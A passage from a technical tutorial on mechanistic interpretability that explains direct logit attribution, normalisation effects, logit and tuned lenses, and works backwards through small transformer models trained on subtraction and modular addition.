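Most language models normalise the stream just before the unembedding. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, then multiplies by a learned vector $\gamma$ entry by entry and adds another learned vector $\beta$. Only the division is a problem. Subtracting the average amounts to multiplying by the fixed matrix $M = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}^T\mathbf{1}$, where $d$ is the length of the stream and $\mathbf{1}$ is a row of $d$ ones. (This has the same form as the matrix $P$ that centres the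 logits, but it acts on the entries of the stream and not on the tokens.) The logits are then

$$\ell = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, x_{\text{final}}\, W_U' + b', \qquad W_U' = M\, \text{diag}(\gamma)\, W_U, \qquad b' = \beta W_U + b_U ,$$

where $b_U$ is the bias on the logits, if there is one. Folding the fixed weights into $W_U$ like this is a one-off change, after which $W_{out} W_U'$ serves as the neuron-to-logit matrix. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. For those, $M$ is the identity.

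Because $\sigma$ depends on the whole residual stream, no fixed matrix can absorb it. Analysts therefore take its value from the run being studied and treat it as a constant, so the terms add up to the true logits for that run. Normalising each part's output separately would be a mistake, because dividing each output by its own standard deviation would make weak contributions look as large as strong ones.

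On a single prompt, the same $1/\sigma$ multiplies every part's contribution. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that this factor therefore changes the sizes of the contributions but not their order. But $\sigma$ varies between prompts, so a head that writes the same vector on two prompts can get different scores.

Holding $\sigma$ fixed ignores the influence that each part has on $\sigma$ itself. Suppose we subtract a part's output $v$ from the final stream and normalise again, which gives a new standard deviation $\sigma'$. The part's true direct effect on the logits is

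$$\frac{v\, W_U'}{\sigma} \;+\; \left(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{1}{\sigma'}\right)(x_{\text{final}} - v)\, W_U' .$$

The left-hand term is the usual attribution. The other term measures how the part rescales everything else, and it can be larger. Suppose a head adds 5 to a logit difference before the division, the rest of the stream adds 100, and $\sigma$ is 10 with the head and 9 without it. The head's attribution is 5/10 = +0.5. But the logit difference after the division is 105/10 = 10.5 with the head and 100/9 = 11.1 without it, so the head's direct effect is about −0.6.

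Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the gap between attribution and direct effect for the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages of text. The gap was 49% of the direct effect's average size, with a confidence interval of 30% to 66%, even though the method's terms add up exactly. They measured it on the raw logit of the correct token. The formula suggests that the error will differ for a logit difference, because the neglected term is proportional to the rest of the stream's contribution to the quantity the analyst chooses.

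Some neurons affect the output almost entirely through this neglected term. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 medium. Each writes a large vector that moves all the logits by nearly the same amount, so its row of the neuron-to-logit matrix is close to zero after centring. But its activation also changes $\sigma$, which stretches or shrinks all the differences among the logits. Replacing any of the three activations with its average raised the model's loss. An analyst ranking neurons by their contributions to a logit difference would miss all three.

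Baroni and colleagues also removed the problem by fine-tuning GPT-2 models to work with a constant in place of $\sigma$. Attribution in the new models matches the direct effect exactly, and the three confidence neurons no longer affect the loss. The change raised GPT-2 small's loss on held-out web text only slightly, to 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a copy that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation. The altered models are more overconfident than the originals, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using them as stand-ins. *IG-Lens* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and integrates through the normalisation, which yields contributions that add up in probability instead of in logits.

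In any model that normalises its final stream, the true direct effect of the top-ranked parts is worth computing alongside their attribution. This takes one subtraction and one renormalisation per part.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens amounts to adding the contributions up layer by layer. If $x^{(k)}$ is the stream after layer $k$ and $\sigma_k$ its standard deviation, the reading is

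$$\frac{1}{\sigma_k}\, x^{(k)}\, W_U' + b' .$$

The lens usually uses a different scale $\sigma_k$ at each layer, so the change from one reading to the next only roughly matches the direct contribution of the layer in between. Using the final $\sigma$ at every layer would make the match exact.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting the output of every later layer to zero. This explains much of its trouble with early layers, because the later layers' outputs may be far from zero on average, and the network may depend on that average as a fixed offset, much as the addition model depends on the constant vector for its equals sign. The paper also reports that the stream's encoding of information drifts from layer to layer, the problem the Jacobian lens addresses.

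The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues found that it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top token was often just the input token. They also averaged the lens's predictions over many texts and compared them with the model's own average output. For most layers of GPT-Neo, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size differ by only 0.0068 bits. A token may therefore rise through the layers of a logit-lens plot because of the lens's bias rather than anything in the prompt.

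Their remedy, the tuned lens, translates each layer's stream before unembedding it:

$$\text{LN}\big(x^{(k)} A_k + b_k\big)\, W_U .$$

The matrix $A_k$ corrects for the drift in encoding, and the vector $b_k$ stands in for the average output of the later layers. Belrose and colleagues froze the model and trained both to make the reading match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The bias fell sharply, and the readings predicted the next token better at every depth. They also ablated the directions in the stream that most influenced the lens, and found that these tended to strongly influence the model's output too.

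The tuned lens measures something different from direct logit attribution. Its translator learns to approximate what later layers usually do, so a good reading at layer 5 means that a linear map can predict the answer from the activations there, even if layer 5 didn't write it. Neither the tuned lens nor the logit lens can reproduce a later nonlinear step. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* describes a head whose output aligns with the answer only after a later MLP layer transforms it, which no linear readout can detect.

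The addition model is an extreme example. A logit-lens reading taken between its heads and neurons would probably show little sign of the answer, although $x_{\text{mid}}$ contains everything the neurons need to compute it. The lenses are useful for seeing roughly where a deep model forms its prediction, but the separate terms are better for dividing a logit among heads and neurons.

### Carrying the split through the whole model

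Direct logit attribution divides a logit among the parts that write to the final stream, but doesn't show which inputs drove a neuron. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) expresses the stream at each position as a sum of components, for example one per input token, and carries each one forward through every layer. It does this by running the model again with the attention strengths, normalisation scales and neuron activations frozen at their original values. Heads and normalisation are then linear, so each component passes through them separately.

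The neurons need a rule, because a neuron has one activation to share among all the components that fed it. If $x_m$ is component $m$ of the stream and $w_j$ is neuron $j$'s column of $W_{in}$, DePass gives the component the fraction

$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{x_m w_j}}{\sum_{m'} e^{x_{m'} w_j}}$$

of the neuron's output. The fractions sum to 1, so nothing gets lost, and the components' final scores add up exactly to the logit.

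Hong and colleagues scored the tokens of the prompt "The capital of France is" for two continuations, "Paris" and "known". For "Paris", "capital" scored 8.94, "France" 5.06, and each of the other tokens between −0.30 and 1.20. For "known", "capital" scored 6.00 and "France" 1.80. The choice of output matters here as well, because "capital" is the most important word for the raw logit of "Paris", but "France" leads by 3.26 to 2.94 for the difference between "Paris" and "known".

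The DePass paper tested its scores by masking the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell. On factual prompts and name prompts, with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, masking the tokens DePass picked lowered that probability more than masking those picked by standard methods based on gradients or attention strengths. When only the top tokens were kept and the rest were masked, the methods performed about equally, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead.

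These tests support the order of the tokens more than the exact scores, which depend on the sharing rule. Suppose that three components add 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron's pre-activation. The total is 2, so a ReLU neuron has an activation of 2, which the rule divides into 1.75, 0.24 and 0.01. The component that lowered the pre-activation gets a small positive credit, and a component that added nothing would also get some, since $e^0 = 1$. The scores also depend on how finely the analyst divides the input. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the two tokens that make up "Catalonia" score 6.16 and 1.27, or 7.43 together, but the word scores 6.38 when treated as one component.

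Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a heuristic and defend it by its results. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, masking the top tenth of tokens under their rule cut the answer's probability by 81%, compared with 59% under a rule that divides each activation in proportion to what the components added. This is a good reason to prefer their rule for finding important tokens in a large model. In a one-layer model, the analyst doesn't need a sharing rule, because the components' shares of each neuron's pre-activation are exact and keep their signs.

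## From neurons back to input tokens in a subtraction model

Direct logit attribution lists neurons and how much each one adds to the output. To explain why those neurons fire on only some prompts, the analyst has to trace back through the pre-activations and the attention heads to the input tokens. The subtraction model from December 2023 is small enough to do this for every prompt.

The model's prompts have the form "a − b =", with a and b from 0 to 99, and a complete line looks like "46 − 16 = + 30". Each number and symbol is one token. The model has one layer, with four attention heads (numbered 0 to 3) and 512 ReLU neurons. Here we need only the answer's sign, which the model predicts at the "=" token. Plus is correct for 5,050 of the 10,000 prompts, counting zero as positive. The model gets the sign right on 98.55% of prompts, with a loss of 0.068.

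### Logit grids and output weights

The model's author began with the grids of the two sign logits, in which minus rises and plus falls once $b$ is larger than $a$. Adding the two grids removed the slope, so the two logits change by roughly equal and opposite amounts. One quantity inside the model could therefore be driving both.

The author checked that the embedding and the heads add very little to the logits directly, which leaves the neurons. The next step was to compare the plus and minus columns of $W_{out} W_U$, each of which has one entry per neuron. The angle $\theta$ between two columns $u$ and $v$ comes from

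$$\cos\theta = \frac{u^T v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert} .$$

The author found an angle of about $0.83\pi$ between the columns (149 degrees, or a cosine of −0.86). Exactly opposite columns would have an angle of $\pi$. Most neurons that raise the minus logit must therefore lower the plus logit, which fits the grids.

This angle is a rough guide because it counts even neurons that never fire, and because it can change without any change in the model's predictions. For example, suppose two neurons each have −1 in the plus column and 1 in the minus column, so the columns point in opposite directions. Adding 2 to each neuron's entry for every token changes the columns to (1, 1) and (3, 3), which point the same way. Each neuron's minus entry is still 2 higher than its plus entry, and softmax cancels the shift shared by all tokens. Centring the columns first removes this ambiguity. Subtracting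 the plus column from the minus column is better still, because it gives each neuron one weight on the logit difference.

### Fitting the pre-activations

On the grid of inputs, the neurons' pre-activations show two main patterns. Some, like neuron 17, rise steadily towards the corner where $b$ is much larger than $a$. Others, like neuron 22, go up and down in waves. The author fitted the same straight-line formula to all 512:

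$$z_j(a,b) \approx c_1 (a-b) + c_2 .$$

For neuron 17, the fit gives $c_1 = -0.024$ and $c_2 = 0.126$. Its pre-activation is about 2.5 when $a = 0$ and $b = 99$, and about −2.25 when $a = 99$ and $b = 0$. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, so the neuron's output grows with $b - a$ on one side of the grid and is flat on the other, like the minus logit.

The fit also shows that neuron 17 switches on when $a - b$ falls below $0.126/0.024 \approx 5$. It therefore fires on every prompt with a negative answer, but also when the answer is zero or a small positive number. If the logits bend at $a = b$, other neurons with different switching points must compensate.

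To pick out the neurons that matter for the sign, the author kept those with $|c_1|$ above 0.001. That left 270 of the 512. The author then ran three tests on the model:

| Change to the model | Loss on the sign | Accuracy on the sign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.068 | 98.55% |
| Set the 270 selected neurons to zero | 3.79 | 12.7% |
| Set the other 242 neurons to zero | 0.069 | 98.53% |
| Replace all 512 pre-activations with their linear fits | 0.080 | 97.93% |

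The last test is the most informative because it checks a formula, not just a list of neurons. Errors rise from 145 prompts to 207, so the straight lines reproduce nearly all of the model's behaviour but miss something on about 60 prompts. Removing the 242 neurons causes only two more errors, which is good evidence that the model can predict the sign without them.

### Splitting a pre-activation by head and token

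So far the account runs from the logits to a formula for the pre-activations. To connect that formula to the tokens, the analyst splits the pre-activation into shares. Write $w_j$ for neuron $j$'s column of $W_{in}$. Then

$$z_j = x_{\text{end}} w_j + \sum_h \sum_i A^h_i \,(t_i W_E + p_i)\, W_{OV}^h w_j + \text{constants},$$

where the constants are the neuron's own bias and any bias on the heads' values. Every term belongs to one head and one source position. Within each term, the token's part, $A^h_i\, t_i W_E W_{OV}^h w_j$, is separate from the position's.

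The same split works in larger models, because a neuron always takes a weighted sum of a stream that is itself a sum. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, build a method on this fact. They trace a logit backwards through a whole language model by splitting each neuron's pre-activation among the parts that wrote to the stream, with the neuron's activation held at the value it had on that run. (Where a model normalises the stream before the MLP layer, the analyst also has to hold the scale fixed.)

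In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) used the simplest version on GPT-2 and Pythia models. They picked neurons whose output weights favour one token, ran prompts that strongly activate them, and multiplied each head's output by the neuron's input weights. One head increased the activation of a neuron that predicts "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as". Two different heads fed a neuron that predicts "number", one in rankings ("peaked at number one") and the other in identification numbers ("passport number"). The neuron's output weights show that it predicts "number", but not that it fires for two separate reasons.

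Describing what a head responds to is harder than computing its share. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 write an explanation of when each head was active, then used the explanation to classify new prompts. The average score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, where 0.5 is chance. Some explanations scored much higher, but the split is clearly more reliable than the descriptions people or models give of it.

A large share can also be the same on every prompt. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues compared name prompts that call for the indirect object with matched control prompts that don't. In the layers that find the repeated name, the heads known to find it appeared among the traced sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts. Parts in the earliest layer appeared about as often on both, so they behaved like a bias. In the subtraction model, the analyst can find such constant shares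 by averaging each share over all 10,000 prompts.

### Why the activation does not split

After ReLU, a neuron's activation generally can't be split into a sum of separate contributions from its inputs. In neuron 17's fitted line, for example, $b$ contributes $0.024b$, $a$ contributes $-0.024a$ and the constants contribute 0.126, but ReLU acts on their total.

| Prompt | Share of a | Share of b | Pre-activation | Activation | Activation without b's share | Activation without a's share |
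|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − 40 | −0.24 | +0.96 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0 | 1.086 |
| 40 − 10 | −0.96 | +0.24 | −0.594 | 0 | 0 | 0.366 |

On the prompt 40 − 10, $b$ adds 0.24 to the pre-activation but has no effect on the activation, because the neuron is off with or without it. On 10 − 40, removing $b$'s share of 0.96 lowers the activation by only 0.846, because ReLU stops the activation from going below zero. The effect of a share on the activation therefore depends on all the other shares.

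The analyst can report exact shares of the pre-activation and say whether the neuron was on, which is enough to explain why it fired. Dividing the activation itself would require a sharing rule like the one in DePass.

### The token-to-neuron matrix

For each head, the author computed the matrix $W_E W_{OV}^h W_{in}$, which leaves out the attention strengths. In the column for neuron 17, the values follow a roughly straight line as the number goes from 0 to 99. The line accounts for 97% of the variation in head 1 and 89% in head 2, but only 68% in head 0 and 53% in head 3, where the values also rise and fall in waves around the line. For neuron 22, a line accounts for less than 5% of the variation in every head.

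The slopes for heads 0 and 1 have the opposite sign from those for heads 2 and 3, and the lines for heads 0 and 3 are almost equal and opposite. If heads 0 and 1 read $b$ and heads 2 and 3 read $a$, adding the lines would give a multiple of $b - a$.

The author later reported a "subtle bug" in the calculation of this matrix, which a follow-up post on the number prediction corrected, so the percentages above may be wrong. The opposite slopes are more reliable because the fits to the pre-activations did not use the matrix. These slopes also show that the effects of $a$ and $b$ cancel when the two numbers are equal.

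None of the three tests in the earlier table could have caught the bug, because they replaced or removed values at the neurons and did not rebuild those values from the tokens. Their good results support the account from the pre-activations to the logits, but are not evidence for the links before that. A simple check of those links would have been to add up the shares from every head and position, plus the constants, and compare the total with the neuron's recorded pre-activation on a few prompts. The two should agree to within rounding error, and usually won't if the matrix is wrong.

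### Where the heads attend

A token's line in the matrix matters only to the extent that the head attends to it. The author plotted histograms of the attention from the equals sign:

| Head | Attention to a | Attention to b | Attention to the minus and equals signs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.1 | about 0.6 | about 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | about 1 | 0 |
| 2 | about 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | about 0.6 | about 0.1 | about 0.3 |

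Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the slopes of heads 0 and 1 for a neuron like 17, and suppose that heads 3 and 2 have the opposite slopes. The four heads then add

$$m_0(0.6b + 0.1a) + m_1 b - m_1 a - m_0(0.6a + 0.1b) = (m_1 + 0.5\,m_0)(b-a).$$

This is the straight line in $b - a$ that the author had fitted to the pre-activations. The author dropped the small attention values of 0.1, which changes the 0.5 to 0.6 but not the form of the result.

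The author's formula keeps an intercept for each pair of heads, but if the lines in a pair are equal and opposite, their intercepts cancel. Neuron 17's offset of 0.126, which sets the point at which the neuron switches on, would then have to come mostly from elsewhere, such as the position vectors, the equals sign or the biases.

### What fixed attention patterns leave out

The calculation above treats the attention strengths from the run as constants, so it shows what the heads moved to the equals sign but not why head 1 reads $b$ while head 2 reads $a$. That is enough for an analyst who needs only the formula for the neuron. In many tasks, though, most of the model's computation goes into determining where to attend.

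Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". Their earlier method, which held the attention patterns fixed, traced the answer to the word "Sally" in the prompt. That is true but nearly useless, since we want to know why the model attended to that word and not another.

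Their remedy starts from the attention score before softmax, which is linear in the query side and linear in the key side. If the stream at the querying position is a sum of vectors $q_m$ and the stream at the other position is a sum of vectors $k_n$, the score is

$$\sum_m \sum_n \frac{q_m W_Q W_K^T k_n^T}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

Each term in an attention score pairs something at the query position with something at the key position. In the Sally example, a small set of heads carried the name to the end of the prompt, and their scores appeared to combine a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the aunt-or-uncle signal on the key side for those heads, the model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic aunt names.

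The sum explains one score at a time, but softmax compares scores across positions, so a head may attend to "Sally" because its score there is high or because its scores elsewhere are low. The analyst also has to look at the other positions, and Kamath and colleagues do not yet have an automatic way to find the important negative terms.

In the subtraction model the comparison is easier. The equals sign is always in the same place, so its query is the same on every prompt. For one head, with $x_a$ and $x_b$ as the starting vectors at the two numbers' positions, the softmax denominator cancels and leaves

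$$\log\frac{A_b}{A_a} = \frac{x_{\text{end}} W_Q W_K^T (x_b - x_a)^T}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

The difference $x_b - x_a$ has a part from the two tokens and a part from the two positions. Exchanging the numbers reverses the sign of the token part but does not change the position part. Head 1 attends to the second number and head 2 to the first, whichever number is larger, so in both heads the position part must outweigh the token part. Both heads therefore choose by position, though the author never analysed their queries and keys.

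The addition model's heads do respond to the numbers themselves. Balcells computed the token part of their attention scores, $x_{\text{end}} W_Q W_K^T W_E^T / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, for each head and number, and found that it rises and falls in waves across the numbers. Fixing the attention patterns in this model would hide a dependence on the input.

### Plus as the default

With the embeddings of both numbers set to zero, the model still favours plus, by 18.6 to 6.21. This lead comes from the remaining position vectors, symbols and biases. Putting this together with the neurons, the author proposed the rule

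$$\ell_+ \approx 18.6 - m\,\text{ReLU}(b-a), \qquad \ell_- \approx 6.21 + m\,\text{ReLU}(b-a),$$

with a positive slope $m$ that the author left unspecified. The model looks for evidence of a negative answer, and predicts plus if there isn't any. When the two numbers are equal, the default gives the right answer with no further work.

Other models can also get subtraction wrong when the two numbers are equal. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained models with two or three layers on longer numbers, with one token per digit. An early model answered "−000000" when the two numbers were the same. Such problems made up 0.0001% of random six-digit examples, so the researchers raised the share to 0.6%. In the two-digit model, equal numbers are 1% of all prompts.

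Quirke and colleagues also propose a different algorithm for finding the sign. It compares the numbers digit by digit from the left, and the first pair of digits that differ determines the sign. A model with one token per number can instead give every number a position on a line and subtract. The linear rule therefore depends on this model and its tokens, and we shouldn't expect to find it in every transformer that does subtraction.

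Large language models have a similar-looking bias, at least before instruction tuning. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025) found that pretrained models often give the right size of a negative answer but leave out the minus sign. OLMo-2-13B was right on 3.7% of problems with negative answers, or 95.6% if the sign is ignored. In three other models, a linear classifier trained on the final layer's activations predicted with at least 99% accuracy whether the answer should be negative.

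Jobanputra and colleagues did not trace the mechanism, so their result does not establish that these models use the small model's rule. It does show why the analyst should start at the logits, since a classifier can find the sign in the activations even when the model fails to use it. In the subtraction model, the neurons' output weights show that the signal reaches the minus logit, and the question is whether it is strong enough to overcome the default.

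### How steep the rule has to be

The author's rule gives plus a head start of $18.6 - 6.21 = 12.39$. Each logit moves by $m$ for every unit of $b - a$, in opposite directions, so minus wins only when

$$2m(b-a) > 12.39 .$$

The difficult prompts are those with $b$ just above $a$. There are 99 prompts with $b - a = 1$ and 98 with $b - a = 2$. If the rule failed only when the difference was 1, it would make 99 errors. If it also failed when the difference was 2, it would make 197. The real model makes 145, about halfway between. In the rule, this corresponds to a near tie at a difference of 2, which requires

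$$m \approx \frac{12.39}{4} \approx 3.1 .$$

Getting half of those 98 prompts wrong would give 148 errors in all, or an accuracy of 98.5%.

We chose this slope to match the accuracy, so the loss provides a separate check. On the 99 prompts with a difference of 1, minus trails plus by 6.2, and each prompt costs about 6.2. On the 98 near ties, each costs $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. All the other prompts cost almost nothing. The average over 10,000 prompts is then

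$$\frac{99 \times 6.2 + 98 \times 0.69}{10{,}000} \approx 0.068,$$

which matches the reported loss. This agreement is encouraging, but it depends on the gap of 12.39, which comes from a model with its number embeddings removed. Neurons like 17 may be partly on in that model and off when $a$ is much larger than $b$. The intact model's grids show logits of about 20 and 0 there, a gap of 20.

The rule also assumes that the logits start to change exactly at $a = b$, but neuron 17 switches on at $a - b \approx 5$. The table below shows the results under different assumptions. In each case, the slope is set so that the two signs tie at $b - a = 2$, and only those two signs are considered.

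| Gap between the logits | Where they start to change | Slope needed | Resulting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.4 | a = b | 3.1 | 0.068 |
| 20 | a = b | 5.0 | 0.11 |
| 12.4 | a − b = 5.25 | 0.85 | 0.028 |

All three versions have the same accuracy, but only the first has the right loss. That supports the author's rule near the boundary, although other patterns of errors could give the same totals.

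Two measurements of the model would settle most of this. With a slope of 3.1, the minus logit should be about 313 on the prompt 0 − 99, and the plus logit about −288. Nearly all the model's errors should be on prompts where $b$ is one or two more than $a$.

The task doesn't require such a steep rule. A logit difference of $k(b - a - \tfrac12)$, with any positive $k$, would have the right sign on every prompt, even without ReLU. This model makes errors next to the boundary because it learned a large default, and a difference of one or two between $a$ and $b$ has to overcome all of it.

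### The result below a coin toss

Under the author's rule, if the 270 selected neurons only supply evidence for minus, removing them in the main ablation should make the model predict plus, its default, on every prompt. Its accuracy would then be 50.5% and its loss about $0.495 \times 12.39 \approx 6.1$.

The ablated model's actual accuracy was 12.7%, with a loss of 3.79. Always predicting the same sign would give about 50%, so the model must either reverse the sign on most prompts or often predict a token that isn't a sign.

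One observation weakly supports the latter. When the author compared the columns of $W_{out} W_U$ for all the tokens, most of the numbers' columns pointed in partly similar directions, so many neurons must raise or lower the numbers' logits together. If the 270 neurons normally lower those logits at the equals sign, removing them could give a number the highest logit. The analyst could check by counting how often each token has the highest logit after the ablation, and by measuring accuracy again with only plus and minus allowed.

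Whatever the explanation, the 270 neurons do more than the rule accounts for. Setting them to zero removes their average output as well as their response to the numbers, and part of the default may come from that average. Nanda and colleagues got a cleaner result in the addition model, where removing the frequencies the algorithm depends on brought performance down to chance. We would expect a fall to chance if an ablation removed only the information about the answer. Accuracy far below chance is a sign that the ablation disturbed something else, so the drop from 98.5% to 12.7% is weaker evidence for the account than its size suggests.

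### The choice of threshold

The cut-off of 0.001 for the slope was arbitrary. Over the full range of $a - b$, from −99 to 99, the pre-activation of a neuron at the cut-off changes by about 0.2. Neuron 17's slope is 24 times larger. A group that includes both of these neurons, along with more than half of all the neurons, only loosely describes where the model computes the sign.

A neuron with a steep slope can still have no effect if its bias keeps it switched off or if its weights on the plus and minus logits are equal. A wave can also pass the test without any real trend. A wave with a frequency of 0.33 cycles per number, one of the frequencies in this model, can give a fitted slope of up to 0.0007 times its amplitude, so it can cross the threshold if its amplitude is 1.5.

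Ranking neurons by covariance with the logit difference would avoid these problems, because covariance reflects the slope, the switching point and the output weight together. The analyst could then keep the top 10 neurons, the top 20 and so on, and plot the accuracy for each set. If 30 neurons were enough, that would be a much more useful finding than 270.

An important strength of the author's test of the other 242 neurons is that it removed them all at once. Quirke and colleagues found that removing parts one at a time can miss a group whose members compensate for each other's loss. When they kept only the parts they had identified as useful in a six-digit model, the model retained about half of its accuracy on subtractions with positive answers and 37% on those with negative ones. Restoring about ten missing attention heads brought both back to at least 94%. In the two-digit model, there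 is no such group among the 242, at least while the 270 are intact.

### Neurons with more than one job

The author noticed that many neurons show both a straight-line trend and waves. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, make working backwards harder because a label that fits one output may be wrong for another.

The waves at the equals sign can't directly help this model predict the number. The model predicts the number at the next position, and in a one-layer model the neurons' outputs at one position never reach another, because the attention heads run before the neurons. But the same weights are used at both positions and were trained for both predictions, so a neuron whose waves are useful at the next position will tend to show them at the equals sign too, whether or not they are useful there.

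These waves can sometimes affect the result. Suppose neuron 17 also carries a wave with an amplitude of 0.1. Since the neuron's slope is 0.024 per unit, the wave can move the switching point by about 4 units of $a - b$ in either direction. The effects may average out over many neurons, but near the boundary even a small remainder could change the sign. The linear fits leave out these waves, which may be why using the fits changes the result on about 60 prompts.

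A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, deliberately produced superposition in a single attention head. The head had to find a matching item using two hidden variables. The researchers compared keys that matched the query on one variable with keys that didn't, while holding the other variable fixed. This isolated the directions the head used for each variable, as long as the two variables together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. When they needed more, the variables shared dimensions, and their effects on the attention score became mixed.

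The subtraction model is probably a different case. It has 512 neurons, and the author described their behaviour with one linear trend and three wave frequencies, so it seems unlikely to have run out of capacity. Sharing weights between two predictions is enough to explain the mixture. Quirke and colleagues saw something similar when they copied parts of an addition model into a larger model and trained the larger model on both addition and subtraction. In one such model, 42 of the 48 copied parts were used for addition, 40 for subtractions with a positive answer and 29 for subtractions with a negative answer, so many of them must have been used for two or three of these tasks.

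For an analyst working backwards, how to describe the neuron matters more than the cause. At the equals sign, neuron 17's pre-activation contains a term of about $0.024(b - a)$, which pushes the model towards minus. This description is more accurate than "neuron 17 detects negative answers", which is too broad, and it lets another term in the same neuron have its own description. In a model this small, the analyst can write out the terms one by one. In larger models, where a neuron may have too many terms to list, researchers often replace neurons with learned features.

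## Reading the answer out of a modular addition model

A straight line in $b - a$ described most of what the subtraction model does with the sign, but it can't describe the addition model because that model's answers start again from 0 after 112. Nanda and colleagues found that the addition model uses waves, which they traced from the logits back to the tokens.

### Logits made of five waves

A wave that repeats $k$ times over the numbers 0 to 112 has the frequency $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Nanda and colleagues approximated the logit of each candidate answer $c$ as a weighted sum of five such waves:

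$$\ell_c \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 .$$

With only five adjustable weights, the formula explains 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits (113 for each of the 12,769 prompts).

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $a+b-c$ is zero or a multiple of 113. For 70 + 50 the right answer is 7, so $a+b-c = 113$. Multiplying by $w_k$ gives $2\pi k$, which is $k$ full turns, so the cosine is 1. The model therefore needs no separate step to subtract 113.

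A single wave would rank the right answer first, but only narrowly. With $k = 14$, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because $14 \times 8 = 112$ is one short of a full cycle. Since 113 is prime, every frequency has a wrong candidate that scores this high, but its distance from the right answer differs between frequencies. The table below shows the sum of the five waves with equal weights.

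| Candidate is off by | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The wrong answers with the highest logits are those off by 16. The right answer's logit is 2.41 higher than theirs, whereas a single wave gives a lead of only 0.0015 over the closest wrong answer. A single wave would have to be about 1,600 times as large to give the same lead, and training penalised large weights.

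We can test this picture with an experiment by Balcells, who removed the contribution of each frequency's neurons in turn and measured the loss. The initial loss was $2.0 \cdot 10^{-7}$. We calculated the middle column from the formula, again with equal weights.

| Frequency removed | Lead over the best wrong answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.76 | 0.024 |
| 42 | 1.10 | 0.0052 |
| 41 | 0.99 | 0.0019 |
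| 35 | 1.44 | 0.00046 |
| 14 | 1.46 | 0.00020 |

The smaller the remaining lead, the higher the loss, except that frequencies 41 and 42 are in the reverse order. The real weights are unequal, and the wave for 42 is one of the two largest, which would explain the exception. Frequency 52 matters most because it does the most to suppress the answers that are off by 16.

### Ten directions in the neuron-to-logit matrix

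The next step back is the matrix $W_{out} W_U$, which has a row of 113 numbers for each neuron. A discrete Fourier transform rewrites such a row as a weighted sum of a constant, 56 cosine waves and 56 sine waves. It loses nothing, since 113 numbers become 113 weights. Let $C_k$ be the row vector with entries $\cos(w_k c)$ and $S_k$ the one with entries $\sin(w_k c)$. The weights for all the neurons at once are

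$$u_k = \tfrac{2}{113}\, W_{out} W_U\, C_k^T, \qquad v_k = \tfrac{2}{113}\, W_{out} W_U\, S_k^T .$$

Each is a column of 512 numbers, or a direction in the space of neuron activations. Only the five key frequencies have weights of any size, so

$$W_{out} W_U \approx \sum_k \big( u_k C_k + v_k S_k \big).$$

The remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The logits therefore depend almost entirely on ten numbers per prompt, $g u_k$ and $g v_k$ for each key frequency.

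Nanda and colleagues calculated these ten numbers for every prompt. At frequency 42, for example, with $\theta = w_{42}a$ and $\varphi = w_{42}b$, they found

$$g u_{42} \approx 64.6 \cos\theta\cos\varphi - 68.5 \sin\theta\sin\varphi .$$

To see what this means, treat a number as a point on a circle. Multiplying the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ by a rotation matrix turns it through a further angle $\varphi$:

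$$(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi & \sin\varphi\\ -\sin\varphi & \cos\varphi\end{pmatrix} = \big(\cos(\theta+\varphi),\ \sin(\theta+\varphi)\big).$$

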